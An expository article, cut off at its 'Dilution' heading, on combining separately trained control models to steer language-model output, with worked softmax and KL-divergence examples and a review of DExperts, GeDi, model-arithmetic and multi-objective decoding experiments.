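# Combining separately trained control models to steer several behaviours of a language model

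## How control models are combined at the output

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to everything that could come next in a text. People who deploy one often want to change how it writes, for example to reduce insults and flattery or make its tone more formal. They can retrain it, instruct it in words, or leave it unchanged and run smaller or specialised *control models* beside it, each of which pushes the output towards or away from one behaviour. At every step, the system adds the control models' scores for each possible next word to the main model's scores, and picks the next word from the result.

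This work belongs to the wider field of controllable text generation. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) says that generated text must meet the stated condition while staying fluent, helpful and varied. Using several controls at once is harder because separately trained models haven't been trained to work together. If one team trains a model against insults and another trains one against flattery, the effect of adding both may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Only experiments can settle some of this, but much of it follows from the arithmetic.

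### Logits and softmax

The *base model* is the model that the controls steer, and its parameters stay fixed throughout. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes generation as a loop. The model takes the text so far as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The program then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. In the book's example, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" include 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Because each drawn token becomes part of the next input, a small change at one step can alter all the text that follows.

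The network does not produce probabilities directly. It produces a *logit* for each token, a score that can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over every token u in the vocabulary.

Under this formula, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens a and b is exp(z(a) − z(b)), so it depends only on those two logits. Economists use the same formula to model how people choose among options, and they call this property independence from irrelevant alternatives. According to *Logit* (Train, 2012), Luce derived the formula from this property in 1959.

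### Multiplying probabilities is adding logits

*Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) is the standard reference for combining models by multiplication. A *product of experts* multiplies the probabilities that the models give to each outcome, then rescales the results to sum to one. It can be sharper than the models in it, unlike the more familiar mixture, which averages their probabilities. Each expert can constrain one property of the outcome tightly and the rest only loosely, and the product will constrain all of those properties tightly. For sentences, Hinton imagined one expert that ensures tenses agree, another that ensures subject and verb agree, and a third that ensures adjectives are in the right order.

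Adding two models' logits and applying softmax gives the same result as multiplying their probabilities and rescaling. A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The summed logits therefore equal the logarithm of the product of the probabilities plus a constant, which softmax removes.

Hinton trained his experts jointly, whereas control models are now trained separately and then added. He also tried training each expert separately as a starting point, which required raising every distribution to a fractional power before multiplying, to weaken each expert's influence. In his simulations, the product initialised this way was "far more likely to become trapped in poor local optima". Current practice is closer to this variant, but the finding concerns initialisation in small models from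 a quarter of a century ago and may well not carry over.

A second difference is that Hinton's product multiplies probabilities of whole data points, which for sequential data means whole sequences. Rescaling that product would require a sum over all possible texts, which is infeasible, so practitioners multiply the language models' next-token probabilities and rescale at every token. The two procedures agree only if the product of the rescaling factors along a text is the same for every text.

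### The formula for several controls

A control is usually a pair of models. The *expert* is trained on text that shows the wanted behaviour, and the *anti-expert* is trained on text that shows the unwanted behaviour. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplies the difference by a number α, and adds the result to the base model's logits. Subtraction removes what the two models have in common. For example, both models in the toxicity pair learned from online comments, so both favour the language of comment sections, and the difference should leave mostly what distinguishes toxic comments from civil ones.

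With several behaviours, each gets its own pair and its own number:

steered z(v) = z(v) + α₁ [z₁⁺(v) − z₁⁻(v)] + α₂ [z₂⁺(v) − z₂⁻(v)] + …

Here z⁺ stands for an expert and z⁻ for an anti-expert. In terms of probabilities, the same rule reads:

steered P(v) ∝ P(v) × [P₁⁺(v) / P₁⁻(v)]^α₁ × [P₂⁺(v) / P₂⁻(v)]^α₂ × …

Each α is a *control strength*. An α of zero turns the control off, an α of one multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, and an α of two multiplies it by the square of that ratio. Liu and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that their formula could include several experts and anti-experts, but they did not try it.

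Other versions choose the anti-expert or scale the weights differently. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) uses the base model as the anti-expert for every specialist and sets all strengths to one, so each specialist contributes its ratio to the base. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) allows any weighted sum of log-probabilities, then divides by the total of the weights. This division has no effect with expert and anti-expert pairs, because the two weights in each pair cancel and the total stays at one. In a plain sum of positively weighted models, however, adding a third model shrinks the share of the other two, so the division couples the controls even if the behaviours themselves don't interact.

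The usual justification for multiplying comes from probability theory. *ECO Decoding* (2025), a method for dialogue systems, is typical. It combines several attributes as a product of classifier probabilities, assuming that the attributes are conditionally independent, meaning that once the text is known, one attribute carries no further information about another. Programmers implement the product as a sum of logits, and the code runs even when real attributes don't satisfy the assumption.

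Before adding the experts, Liu and colleagues set the probabilities of the base model's less likely tokens to zero. A control can then reorder the remaining candidates, but it can't bring back a discarded token, however high a probability the expert assigns it.

### Modular control and separable control

*Modular control* means that a developer can add, remove or replace one control model without retraining the others. The formula allows this because each control is a separate term in a sum.

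*Separable control* is a stronger property than modularity. It means that changing the control strength for one behaviour leaves the other behaviours unchanged. A modular system may lack this property, because a control model that can be removed cleanly may still affect other behaviours while it is active.

Even a single control shows the gap. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, their largest toxicity pair cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 0.520 to 0.128. It also raised the perplexity of the text, a measure of how improbable another language model finds it, from 25.45 to 32.41. Setting α to zero undoes both changes, so the control is fully modular, and yet while it is on it moves something other than toxicity. (Human raters judged the steered and unsteered text equally fluent, so perplexity may overstate the damage.)

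*Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) studies plug-in modules that control sentiment and topic. On a single attribute, the best results from models fine-tuned for both attributes were worse than the best results from models fine-tuned for that attribute alone. This is weak evidence about combining separately trained controls, because the two-attribute models were built specifically for that pair.

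### A worked example

Suppose the text so far is "Your plan is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The base model assigns probabilities of 0.50 to "great", 0.30 to "flawed" and 0.20 to "stupid". A control against insults multiplies the probability of "stupid" by 1/8, and a control against flattery multiplies the probability of "great" by 1/4. Each control leaves the other two tokens unchanged.

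The formula easily produces such multipliers. Suppose the anti-expert for insults assigns the three tokens probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, while the expert assigns each one third. The ratios of expert to anti-expert are 3.33, 3.33 and 0.42. Rescaling cancels any factor common to all tokens, so these ratios are equivalent to multipliers of 1, 1 and 1/8.

Take the flattery control by itself. Multiplying gives 0.125, 0.30 and 0.20, which sum to 0.625, and dividing each by 0.625 restores a total of one. The other cases work the same way:

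| Token | Base model | Insult control only | Flattery control only | Both controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "great" | 0.500 | 0.606 | 0.200 | 0.278 |
| "flawed" | 0.300 | 0.364 | 0.480 | 0.667 |
| "stupid" | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.320 | 0.056 |

The effects of the two controls add exactly when measured as changes in the log-odds between pairs of tokens. The insult control shifts the log-odds of "stupid" against "flawed" by −2.08 (the logarithm of 1/8), whether the flattery control is on or off. The flattery control shifts the log-odds of "great" against "flawed" by −1.39 (the logarithm of 1/4), whether the insult control is on or off. Neither control changes the log-odds of the other's token against "flawed".

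The flattery control contains nothing about insults, but it raises the probability of "stupid" from 0.200 to 0.320. It lowers the probability of "great" by 0.30, and softmax divides that amount among the remaining tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities, three parts to "flawed" and two parts to "stupid". This property is called independence from irrelevant alternatives, and it means that softmax ignores how similar the tokens are. A person who decided against "great" would probably say something a little less warm, such as "flawed", and would not become more inclined to say "stupid". Similarly, the insult control alone raises the probability of "great" from 0.500 to 0.606.

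Whether these two controls are separable therefore depends on the scale of measurement. So does their *interaction*, which is the effect of the two controls together minus the sum of their separate effects. For the probability of "stupid", the separate effects are −0.170 and +0.120, which sum to −0.050. The joint effect is −0.144, so the interaction is about −0.095. For the log-odds of "stupid" against "flawed", the interaction is zero. The results of experiments that measure interaction therefore depend on which scale they use.

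Zero interaction does not guarantee separability either. In one example, the odds of "stupid" against everything else are 1 to 4 in the base model, 8 to 17 with the flattery control, 1 to 32 with the insult control, and 1 to 17 with both. The flattery control multiplies the odds by 32/17 with or without the insult control, so the effects add on the log-odds scale with no interaction. The flattery control still nearly doubles the odds of an insult.

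The probabilities determine what text the reader sees. If a developer had tuned the insult control alone and found an insult probability of 0.030 acceptable, switching on the flattery control would raise it to 0.056. Bringing it back to 0.030 would take a multiplier of about 1/15 instead of 1/8, or roughly 30 per cent more control strength. The system is modular in that no retraining is necessary, but its settings have to be tuned together.

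The size of the leak depends on how much probability a control removes. If a control multiplies the probability p of a token by a factor m, the probability of every other token is multiplied by 1 / (1 − p(1 − m)). When m is 1/4, this factor is 1.6 for p = 0.50 but only about 1.015 for p = 0.02, which is too small to notice. A real vocabulary also spreads the removed probability over tens of thousands of tokens, most of them harmless, so a three-token example makes the leak look more dramatic than it usually is. But the leak is largest where the base model strongly favours the behaviour that the control suppresses, and those are the cases for which people build controls.

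The example also understates the disturbance, because each control in it changes only one token, while real control models score the entire vocabulary. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that a linear combination biases the whole distribution even when only a few tokens matter for the attribute. They designed an operator that limits the bias to tokens the control model rates higher than the base model does. This removes much of the unwanted disturbance, but all other tokens keep their original probabilities only "up to a normalization constant", so they still shift through normalization, as in the example.

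### Trained controls and prompted controls

The formula does not specify where the control logits come from. Dekoninck and colleagues list three sources used in earlier work: a classifier, a smaller fine-tuned model, and the base model under a different prompt. The first two require training in advance, but the third does not because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, a prompt changes the context and the network's activations without changing its weights.

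Trained controls take more compute and memory than untrained ones. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) notes that DExperts and GeDi, an earlier method that uses a model trained to write with or without a given attribute, both need separately trained auxiliary models and extra runs of those models at every token. These requirements grow with the number of attributes, and *ECO Decoding* calls the design inefficient because it keeps one model per attribute value in memory.

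Prompted controls run the same network more than once on the same text. *PromptCD* (2026) contrasts the predictions made under an instruction that encourages a behaviour with those made under one that discourages it. To strengthen a custom persona, *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) contrasts a custom system prompt, the standing instruction that sets a chatbot's role, with a default one such as "You are a helpful assistant". The algebra is the same as before. *OGLS-SD* (2026), a training method for reasoning, writes it for any positive and negative condition, and uses correct and incorrect attempts at a problem as its conditions.

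Trained and prompted controls can fail in different ways. A trained control can reproduce unwanted features of its training data. When Liu and colleagues generated text directly from sentiment experts trained on film reviews, the text tended to drift towards films whatever the subject. Subtracting an anti-expert should cancel this kind of drift. A prompted control depends on what the base model associates with the words of the prompt, and one prompt can combine several behaviours. To reduce toxicity, *Palette of Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a single sentence that rules out negative stereotypes, threats, sexually explicit language and profanity, which a developer might well want to control separately. Two prompted controls also share every parameter with each other and with the base model, so their mistakes are probably more alike than those of models trained on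 different data, though this is a conjecture.

Much of the evidence on combining several attributes comes from prompted controls. Dekoninck and colleagues built their multi-attribute formulas from one chat model under different system prompts. The only trained part was a classifier for educational content. Yang and colleagues also used prompts instead of training a model for each attribute. These experiments directly test adding logits, but they provide only indirect evidence about combining controls that different people trained on different data.

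## The view that controls are independent dials

On the most optimistic reading of the formula, every control strength is a dial. A developer would train a pair of control models once for each behaviour, leave the base model unchanged, and then set each strength to suit the product or the user. Ten behaviours that can each be on or off make 1,024 combinations, and retraining would require a separate model for each combination wanted. Ten pairs of control models, each trained on data labelled for only one behaviour, would cover all the combinations and every setting in between.

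Dekoninck and colleagues also argue against describing the wanted behaviour in a prompt instead. It is hard to describe exactly how formal a text should be, and an instruction such as "do not mention cats" may make a model more likely to mention cats. A number can take any value, and a negative number pushes the model away from the attribute.

If controls are independent dials, turning one up must predictably change the behaviour it targets. It must also leave the behaviours targeted by the other controls unchanged, whatever strengths the developer chooses. There is good evidence for the first requirement but very little for the second, mainly because the best-known experiments didn't measure it.

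### DExperts: one control at a time

The current form of this view goes back to DExperts. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, with experts and anti-experts fine-tuned from GPT-2 models of three sizes. The training text came from Jigsaw, a public collection of online comments that human annotators had checked for toxicity. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no annotator had marked.

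They set the control strength to 2.0 after looking at how toxicity traded off against fluency. The system then generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The Perspective API classifier scored each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as toxic. The table gives the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts, then the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic, then perplexity. GeDi is a rival method.

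| System | Average maximum toxicity | Chance of any toxic continuation | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| Anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| DExperts, small pair | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 |
| DExperts, large pair | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |

The expert has little effect when it generates text alone, so most of the effect comes from the contrast between the two models. The small pair reduces toxicity slightly more than the large pair but makes the text less fluent. Each control model can therefore be much smaller than the base model, which is encouraging for anyone who wants many dials.

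In the anti-expert-only run, Liu and colleagues used the base model in place of the expert. Toxicity still fell substantially, but perplexity doubled and the text became more repetitive, with the measure of variety in three-word sequences dropping from 0.85 to 0.73. They attributed this to a less effective contrast. Without a matched expert to cancel the style of comment sections, the subtraction suppresses that style as well as toxicity. The side effects of a control therefore depend on how well its expert and anti-expert match in everything except the target behaviour.

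Human raters also found the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's, but the effect was more modest. Comparing single continuations, they judged the steered text less toxic 10 per cent more often than the reverse. This doesn't conflict with the table, which counts the worst of 25 attempts. Liu and colleagues warn that automatic classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities. A toxicity control could therefore lower its score partly by steering away from such mentions, and scores for toxicity, fluency and variety would not reveal this.

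Two further runs support the idea that dials take little data and computing time to train and are easy to move between models. With training sets of only 40,960 tokens each, which is about 650 comments and three minutes of fine-tuning on one graphics processor, the pair reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level. More data reduced it further. Liu and colleagues also applied their GPT-2 pair to GPT-3 Ada, which they could reach only through OpenAI's interface. The interface returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens, but the chance of any toxic continuation still fell from 0.515 to 0.111.

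### Sentiment as a two-way dial

The sentiment control looks most like a dial. Liu and colleagues trained one model on about 4,000 positive film reviews and another on about 4,000 negative ones. With the same two models, a strength of +3.2 steered the text towards positive sentiment and −3.2 steered it towards negative. On prompts that GPT-2 continued positively 50.0 per cent of the time, the share of positive continuations rose to 94.5 per cent at +3.2 and fell to 3.8 per cent at −3.2. Perplexity rose from about 29 to about 46 at both strengths.

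Between these extremes, sentiment and fluency changed smoothly. Liu and colleagues chose a strength of 3.2 because above that, each further gain in sentiment came with a larger loss of fluency. They suggest that users could adjust the strength, setting it high for aggressive marketing copy and lower for a friendly chatbot.

Steering is less effective when the context favours the opposite behaviour. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, full positive steering produced positive text only 36.4 per cent of the time. A control's setting determines how strongly it steers the model, but how much of the behaviour appears also depends on how the model would have continued the text without steering.

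Steering away from a behaviour also had a different effect from steering towards its opposite. With only a negative anti-expert, at a strength of 2.0, the share of positive text on those difficult prompts was 4.4 per cent. Subtracting a model of negative text penalises certain words but does little to determine which words replace them. Removing several undesired behaviours with anti-experts alone is likely to present the same difficulty for each.

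A small rewriting trial suggests that a sentiment control can change more than sentiment. Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with BART, a model that can reproduce an input sentence, and steered it with the sentiment pair. At a strength of −4.0, a sentence about cats playing with yarn became one about cats playing with "rotten cereal". At +2.0, a review that praised the food and complained about rude staff became "A very nice restaurant". The control was meant to change the tone, but it also changed the facts. This is probably because the control models were given only the new text, not the original, so nothing in their scores favoured keeping the original content. Liu and colleagues presented these examples as preliminary, and three sentences are too few to establish how often this happens.

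All of these results concern one control at a time. The toxicity pair and the sentiment pair steered the same base model, so Liu and colleagues could have run them together without new training, but they never did. They also did not report the sentiment of the detoxified text or the toxicity of the text with altered sentiment. DExperts is the origin of the dial picture, but its evidence, though strong, covers only single controls.

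### Why the base model picks the candidates

Before adding the controls, Liu and colleagues used a standard technique called nucleus sampling to limit the candidates to the smallest set of the base model's most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least 0.9. Language models estimate the probabilities of rare tokens poorly, and sampling from the whole vocabulary eventually draws one that makes no sense.

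Control models make this problem worse, because the formula uses the ratio of two small, unreliable probabilities. Suppose the base model gives a meaningless fragment a probability of one in a million, while the expert happens to give it one in ten thousand and the anti-expert one in ten million. The ratio is 1,000, and a strength of 2.0 squares it to a million. The fragment's weight before rescaling is now 1, equal to the total for the entire vocabulary before steering, although all three models give it a low probability. With several controls, the ratios and their errors multiply. Choosing the candidate tokens before applying the controls excludes such fragments, however large the ratios become.

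Truncating the candidate list keeps the combined controls from producing nonsense, but it also limits what they can do. When the base model gives a single token a probability above 0.9, that token is the only candidate, and no control has any effect at that step.

### GeDi, a dial made from a classifier

GeDi, which Krause and colleagues introduced in 2020, reaches a similar result by another route. It uses one small language model that has learned to write under a label, such as "toxic" or "non-toxic". Instead of adding the model's logits, GeDi turns it into a classifier. For each candidate token, it compares how probable the text would be under each label and applies Bayes' rule. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, the rule is:

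P(non-toxic | text) = P(text | non-toxic) / [P(text | non-toxic) + P(text | toxic)]

GeDi then multiplies the base model's probability for the token by this value, raised to a power that serves as the control strength.

Unlike DExperts, GeDi penalises toxic tokens more than it favours non-toxic ones, because it multiplies each token's probability by another probability, which can't exceed one. Suppose one candidate token is ten times as probable under "non-toxic" as under "toxic", a second is equally probable under both, and a third is ten times as probable under "toxic". At a strength of one, DExperts with the same ratios would multiply their probabilities by 10, 1 and 0.1, while GeDi would multiply them by 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09. GeDi's multiplier for the neutral token is 5.5 times the one for the toxic token, but its multiplier for the non-toxic token is only 1.8 times the one for the neutral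 token.

Liu and colleagues found that GeDi steered less strongly than DExperts and produced less fluent text. When steered towards positive sentiment on neutral prompts, GeDi produced positive text 86.0 per cent of the time, against 94.5 per cent for DExperts, and its perplexity was higher, at 58 against 46. They conclude that combining the models' probabilities directly is better than using them to estimate the probability of a class.

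### The theorem behind model arithmetic

Dekoninck and colleagues gave the dials a mathematical meaning. Raising a classifier's probability to a power makes sense under Bayes' rule only when the power is one. A strength of 2 has no such interpretation, and neither has a negative strength. They replaced the Bayesian reading with an optimisation problem, which they stated in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, usually shortened to KL divergence. It measures how far one distribution P lies from another distribution Q:

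D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)], with the sum running over every token v.

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it isn't symmetric. In the three-token example with "great", "flawed" and "stupid", the flattery control changed the probabilities from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.20, 0.48 and 0.32. The divergence of the steered distribution from the base distribution is 0.193, and in the other direction it is 0.223.

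Now take several models Q₁, Q₂ and so on, with strengths λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and look for the distribution P that makes the weighted total of its divergences as small as possible:

λ₁ D(P‖Q₁) + λ₂ D(P‖Q₂) + …

The theorem gives the solution as the softmax of the weighted average of the log-probabilities:

log P(v) = (1/Λ) [λ₁ log Q₁(v) + λ₂ log Q₂(v) + …] + constant, where Λ is the sum of the strengths.

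The proof takes a few lines. Call the distribution on the right R. Writing out the logarithms in the weighted total and collecting terms turns the whole expression into Λ D(P‖R) plus a number that doesn't depend on P. If Λ is positive, the expression is smallest when D(P‖R) is zero, which means that P equals R. If Λ is negative, the task becomes to get as far from R as possible, and that has no useful answer. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore assume a positive total. (Their full version also lets the strengths differ from token to token, as long as the total is the same for every token.)

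DExperts fits the theorem with strengths of 1 for the base model, α for the expert and −α for the anti-expert, which sum to 1. At each token, it finds the distribution that stays close to the base model and the expert and far from the anti-expert. This supports the dial view because it gives every strength a definite meaning, including the negative ones.

The theorem guarantees the best compromise under the stated weights, but it does not guarantee that each dial has an independent effect. It holds for any models, including ones that contradict each other. Suppose there are two tokens, and one control assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while another assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. At equal strengths, the optimal compromise is 0.5 and 0.5. This satisfies the theorem, but neither control has its intended effect.

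### The experiment with several dials

Dekoninck and colleagues then tested whether the strengths behave like dials when several are active. They used Llama-2-Chat, a conversational model from 2023, and built two formulas:

F₁ = λ₁ happy + λ₂ simple + λ₃ union(helpful, sports) + (1 − λ₃) helpful

F₂ = helpful + λ₄ union(helpful, formal) + λ₅ educational + λ₆ simple

Each word stands for the same chat model under a different system prompt, except "educational", which is a trained classifier. The "union" operator takes the higher of two models' probabilities for each token. The researchers varied one strength at a time, held the others at 1, and had each version complete 1,000 tasks from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Classifiers scored the replies for sentiment, formality and topic, and a formula based on average word length scored them for simplicity.

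Every attribute rose smoothly with its own strength, and all but sports rose almost linearly. Sports changed little until its relative strength passed 1.0, then rose above the level achieved by a sports prompt alone. Fluency fell only slightly, with a highest perplexity of 6.2, compared with 4.8 for the worst of the prompted models without any arithmetic. At the top setting of the educational classifier, the model occasionally replaced real words with invented ones.

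This is the best evidence in either paper that the controls work as independent dials, since each kept its effect while others were on. But the main figure plots only the attribute whose strength is being varied. It shows that sentiment rises as the sentiment control is turned up, without showing what happens to simplicity or sports. Each attribute's line could be straight even if turning up its control changed the others a lot.

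Turning one dial is likely to disturb the others somewhat, because the formula divides by the total strength. In F₁ the total is λ₁ + λ₂ + 1. If the simplicity dial stays at 1 while the happiness dial turns from −1 to 1, the total rises from 1 to 3, and the effective weight of the simple prompt falls from 1 to one third. The sports dial doesn't cause this dilution, because the term with 1 − λ₃ cancels the change, and neither does the classifier, which adds nothing to the total. Matched pairs of experts and anti-experts also avoid it, but the behaviours themselves may still interact.

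The appendices plot perplexity at every setting but don't measure one attribute while another varies. They also include randomly selected replies at the extreme settings, and some of these fit the arithmetic. When asked to describe the taste of chicken soup with the happiness dial at −1, the system replied, "Chicken soup taste yummy like soup." Its reply to the other task at that setting began by greeting the user as "little buddy". Both replies read as if the simple prompt had been applied too strongly. That prompt asks the model to address the user as if they were five years old, and at this setting it has three times its usual effective weight.

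Other replies suggest that a dial can change more than style. With the simplicity dial at −1, under both formulas, the model answered the soup question by saying that an AI cannot taste things. The unsteered model worked out 72 + 8 × 3 as 83, but with the educational classifier at 2 or 6 it gave the correct answer, 96. (The appendix prints a different sum as the question, presumably by mistake.) If real, that effect would be welcome, but it would still mean that a topic dial had changed accuracy. These are single replies, and the unsteered model also gave an odd answer about the soup, so they are a reason to measure cross-effects but can't replace that measurement.

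Nearly all the dials were created by prompting, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about trained controls. The attributes were mostly styles and topics, and none was a behaviour that a developer would want to suppress, such as insults or flattery.

### A re-evaluation under equal conditions

Researchers usually test their own systems with their own prompts and classifiers, which makes published results hard to compare. Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, ran twelve systems on the same four sets of prompts and scored them with the same classifiers. They requested positive and negative text equally often and measured how often the output was classified as requested, averaged over three sentiment classifiers.

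GeDi produced the requested sentiment 91.2 per cent of the time and the requested topic 84.0 per cent of the time, close to the best result in each category. The sentiment figure varied considerably between classifiers, from 95.0 and 97.6 per cent with two of them to 81.0 per cent with the third.

DExperts came last for sentiment, at 50.4 per cent. On the neutral prompts that Liu and colleagues had used, it scored 50.5 per cent, against 95.4 in the original paper. The settings that Lorandi and Belz list for DExperts include a control strength of 0.0, at which the formula returns the base model's output, so the low scores may not be a failure to replicate.

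An unsteered model would also get this score. If a model writes positive text with probability p regardless of the request, it succeeds with probability p when the request is positive and 1 − p when it is negative, so the average is 50 per cent for every p. If the scripts ran with the listed value, the control was off throughout the experiment. Lorandi and Belz don't discuss this, so the explanation is an inference, but it is much more likely than a method working in one laboratory and having no effect in another, and the result shouldn't count against DExperts.

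The same study includes a test on other systems that bears directly on the dial view. Lorandi and Belz requested a sentiment and a topic at once, and counted a text as correct only if it had both. Most earlier work averages the two success rates, which hides how often a text meets only one request. One system, Prior CTG, averages 75.2 per cent but meets both requests only 53.9 per cent of the time. The next table compares these results with those for single requests, all scored by majority vote of three classifiers. The last column is the product of the two success rates in the joint test, which is how often a text would meet both requests if success on one were statistically independent of success on the other.

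| System | Sentiment alone | Sentiment, joint test | Topic alone | Topic, joint test | Both correct | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior CTG | 92.4 | 85.5 | 82.7 | 64.9 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| PPLM | 73.2 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 86.6 | 51.9 | 51.7 |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted | 89.1 | 87.6 | 56.0 | 55.7 | 48.4 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B, prompted | 77.0 | 67.9 | 46.8 | 40.7 | 29.3 | 27.6 |

(The prompted models had no worked examples in their prompts. A fifth system, Multi CTG, scored 50.1 per cent for sentiment, 24.9 for topic and 12.5 for both. With two sentiments and four topics that is pure chance, so its controls were probably not working either.)

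The last two columns nearly agree, so within the joint test a text with the right sentiment was about as likely as any other to have the right topic. The dial view requires a different kind of independence, in which a control's success rate stays the same when another control is turned on. Under joint control, the sentiment rate dropped clearly for three of the four systems and barely changed for Llama 2, which received both requests in a single prompt.

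PPLM is the closest of the four to a panel of separate controls. It uses classifiers trained separately from the language model to adjust the model's activations as it writes. When a topic control was also running, PPLM's sentiment score fell from 73.2 to 59.7 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the sentiment control lost more than half of its effect. Both sentiment tests used the same settings. PPLM's topic score rose in the joint test, but Lorandi and Belz used a larger step size there than in the single-control test, which may explain the whole increase. PPLM changes activations rather than logits, so its loss doesn't carry over directly to DExperts or GeDi, and the joint test included neither of them.

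## The view that controls are rewards to be traded off

When Lorandi and Belz ran a topic control alongside PPLM's sentiment control, the sentiment control lost more than half of its effect. On this view, each control model stands for a *reward*, a number that measures how good a reply is in one respect, and combining control models means deciding how much each reward should count. A developer may want two things that no single reply can fully provide, such as the most useful answer and the most cautious one, so some loss on each side is to be expected. Someone who thinks of controls as dials would see that loss as a fault, but here full independence isn't the aim.

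Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked this view out mathematically in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* and named their method multi-objective decoding, or MOD. A developer starts from one *reference model* and fine-tunes a separate copy of it, called a specialist, for each reward. A user then chooses weights that sum to one, say 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and MOD combines the specialists' outputs to aim for a high weighted sum of the rewards. As with the dials, changing the weights requires no retraining.

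### How a specialist encodes its reward

A model trained only to maximise a reward tends to find odd text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The specialist π is the distribution over replies that maximises

average reward of π's replies − β D(π‖π_ref)

Here D is the KL divergence, now taken over whole replies instead of single tokens, and β sets how much each unit of departure costs. The solution is

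π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

where y is a complete reply and R(y) its reward. The proof follows that of Dekoninck and colleagues' theorem: the quantity to be maximised equals a constant minus β times the divergence of π from this distribution.

Taking logarithms turns the formula round:

R(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + constant

The specialist's probabilities therefore give the reward, apart from a constant that is the same for every reply, so MOD doesn't need the reward models after training.

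Now take several specialists, all trained from the same reference model with the same β. The ideal model for the weighted sum w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … is proportional to π_ref(y) times the exponential of that sum divided by β. Substituting the recovered rewards gives

π_ref(y) × [π₁(y) / π_ref(y)]^w₁ × [π₂(y) / π_ref(y)]^w₂ × …

This is the familiar formula for experts and anti-experts, with the reference model as both the base model and every anti-expert. The total power of π_ref is one minus the sum of the weights, which is zero, so it drops out:

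π*(y) ∝ π₁(y)^w₁ × π₂(y)^w₂ × …

To see what the product does, suppose there are only four possible replies, the reference model assigns them equal probability, and β is 1. The last two columns give the ideal model for the average of the two rewards and for their sum.

| Reply | Humour reward | Harmlessness reward | Humour specialist | Harmlessness specialist | Weights of ½ each | Full sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
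| Cruel joke | 1 | −1 | 0.474 | 0.064 | 0.215 | 0.175 |
| Stern refusal | −1 | 1 | 0.064 | 0.474 | 0.215 | 0.175 |
| Gentle joke | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.355 | 0.475 |
| Dull fact | 0 | 0 | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.175 |

The gentle joke is neither specialist's most probable reply, but it is the most probable reply in the product. This works only because of the penalty. Without it, the humour specialist would put all its probability on the cruel joke, and the harmlessness specialist would put all of its on the refusal. Swapping the rewards of the gentle joke and the dull fact would then change neither specialist, so no way of combining them could identify the good compromise. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that if a penalty lets a specialist reduce a reply's probability to exactly zero, any method that uses only the specialists can fall arbitrarily far short of the best compromise.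 The KL penalty and several related penalties, for which they derive similar rules, don't allow zeros.

### From whole replies to single tokens

Rescaling the product is infeasible for complete replies, so Shi and colleagues instead look for the reply with the highest probability under the reference model among those whose weighted reward reaches a threshold. They prove that the reply with the largest product solves this problem for some threshold. Finding that reply needs no rescaling, but it still requires searching through all possible replies.

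The program they ran uses a simpler, greedy rule that adds the specialists' weighted logits at each step and takes the token with the highest total. No theorem covers this rule. Shi and colleagues say it reduces performance only slightly, though they list possible degradation among their work's limitations.

The greedy rule can fail. Suppose a humour specialist and a harmlessness specialist, with equal weights, both give the opening "Here's a joke" a probability of 0.6 and "Here's a riddle" 0.4. After the first opening, the humour specialist produces a cruel joke 99 per cent of the time and a bland one otherwise, while the harmlessness specialist does the reverse. After the second, both always produce the same clean riddle. The greedy rule picks the joke because both specialists give that opening the higher probability. But the weighted product for either joke is the square root of 0.594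 × 0.006, or about 0.06, while for the riddle it is 0.4. The rule compares only next tokens, so it can't take into account how much the specialists' probabilities differ after the joke opening. How often this happens in real text would have to be measured.

### Dilution

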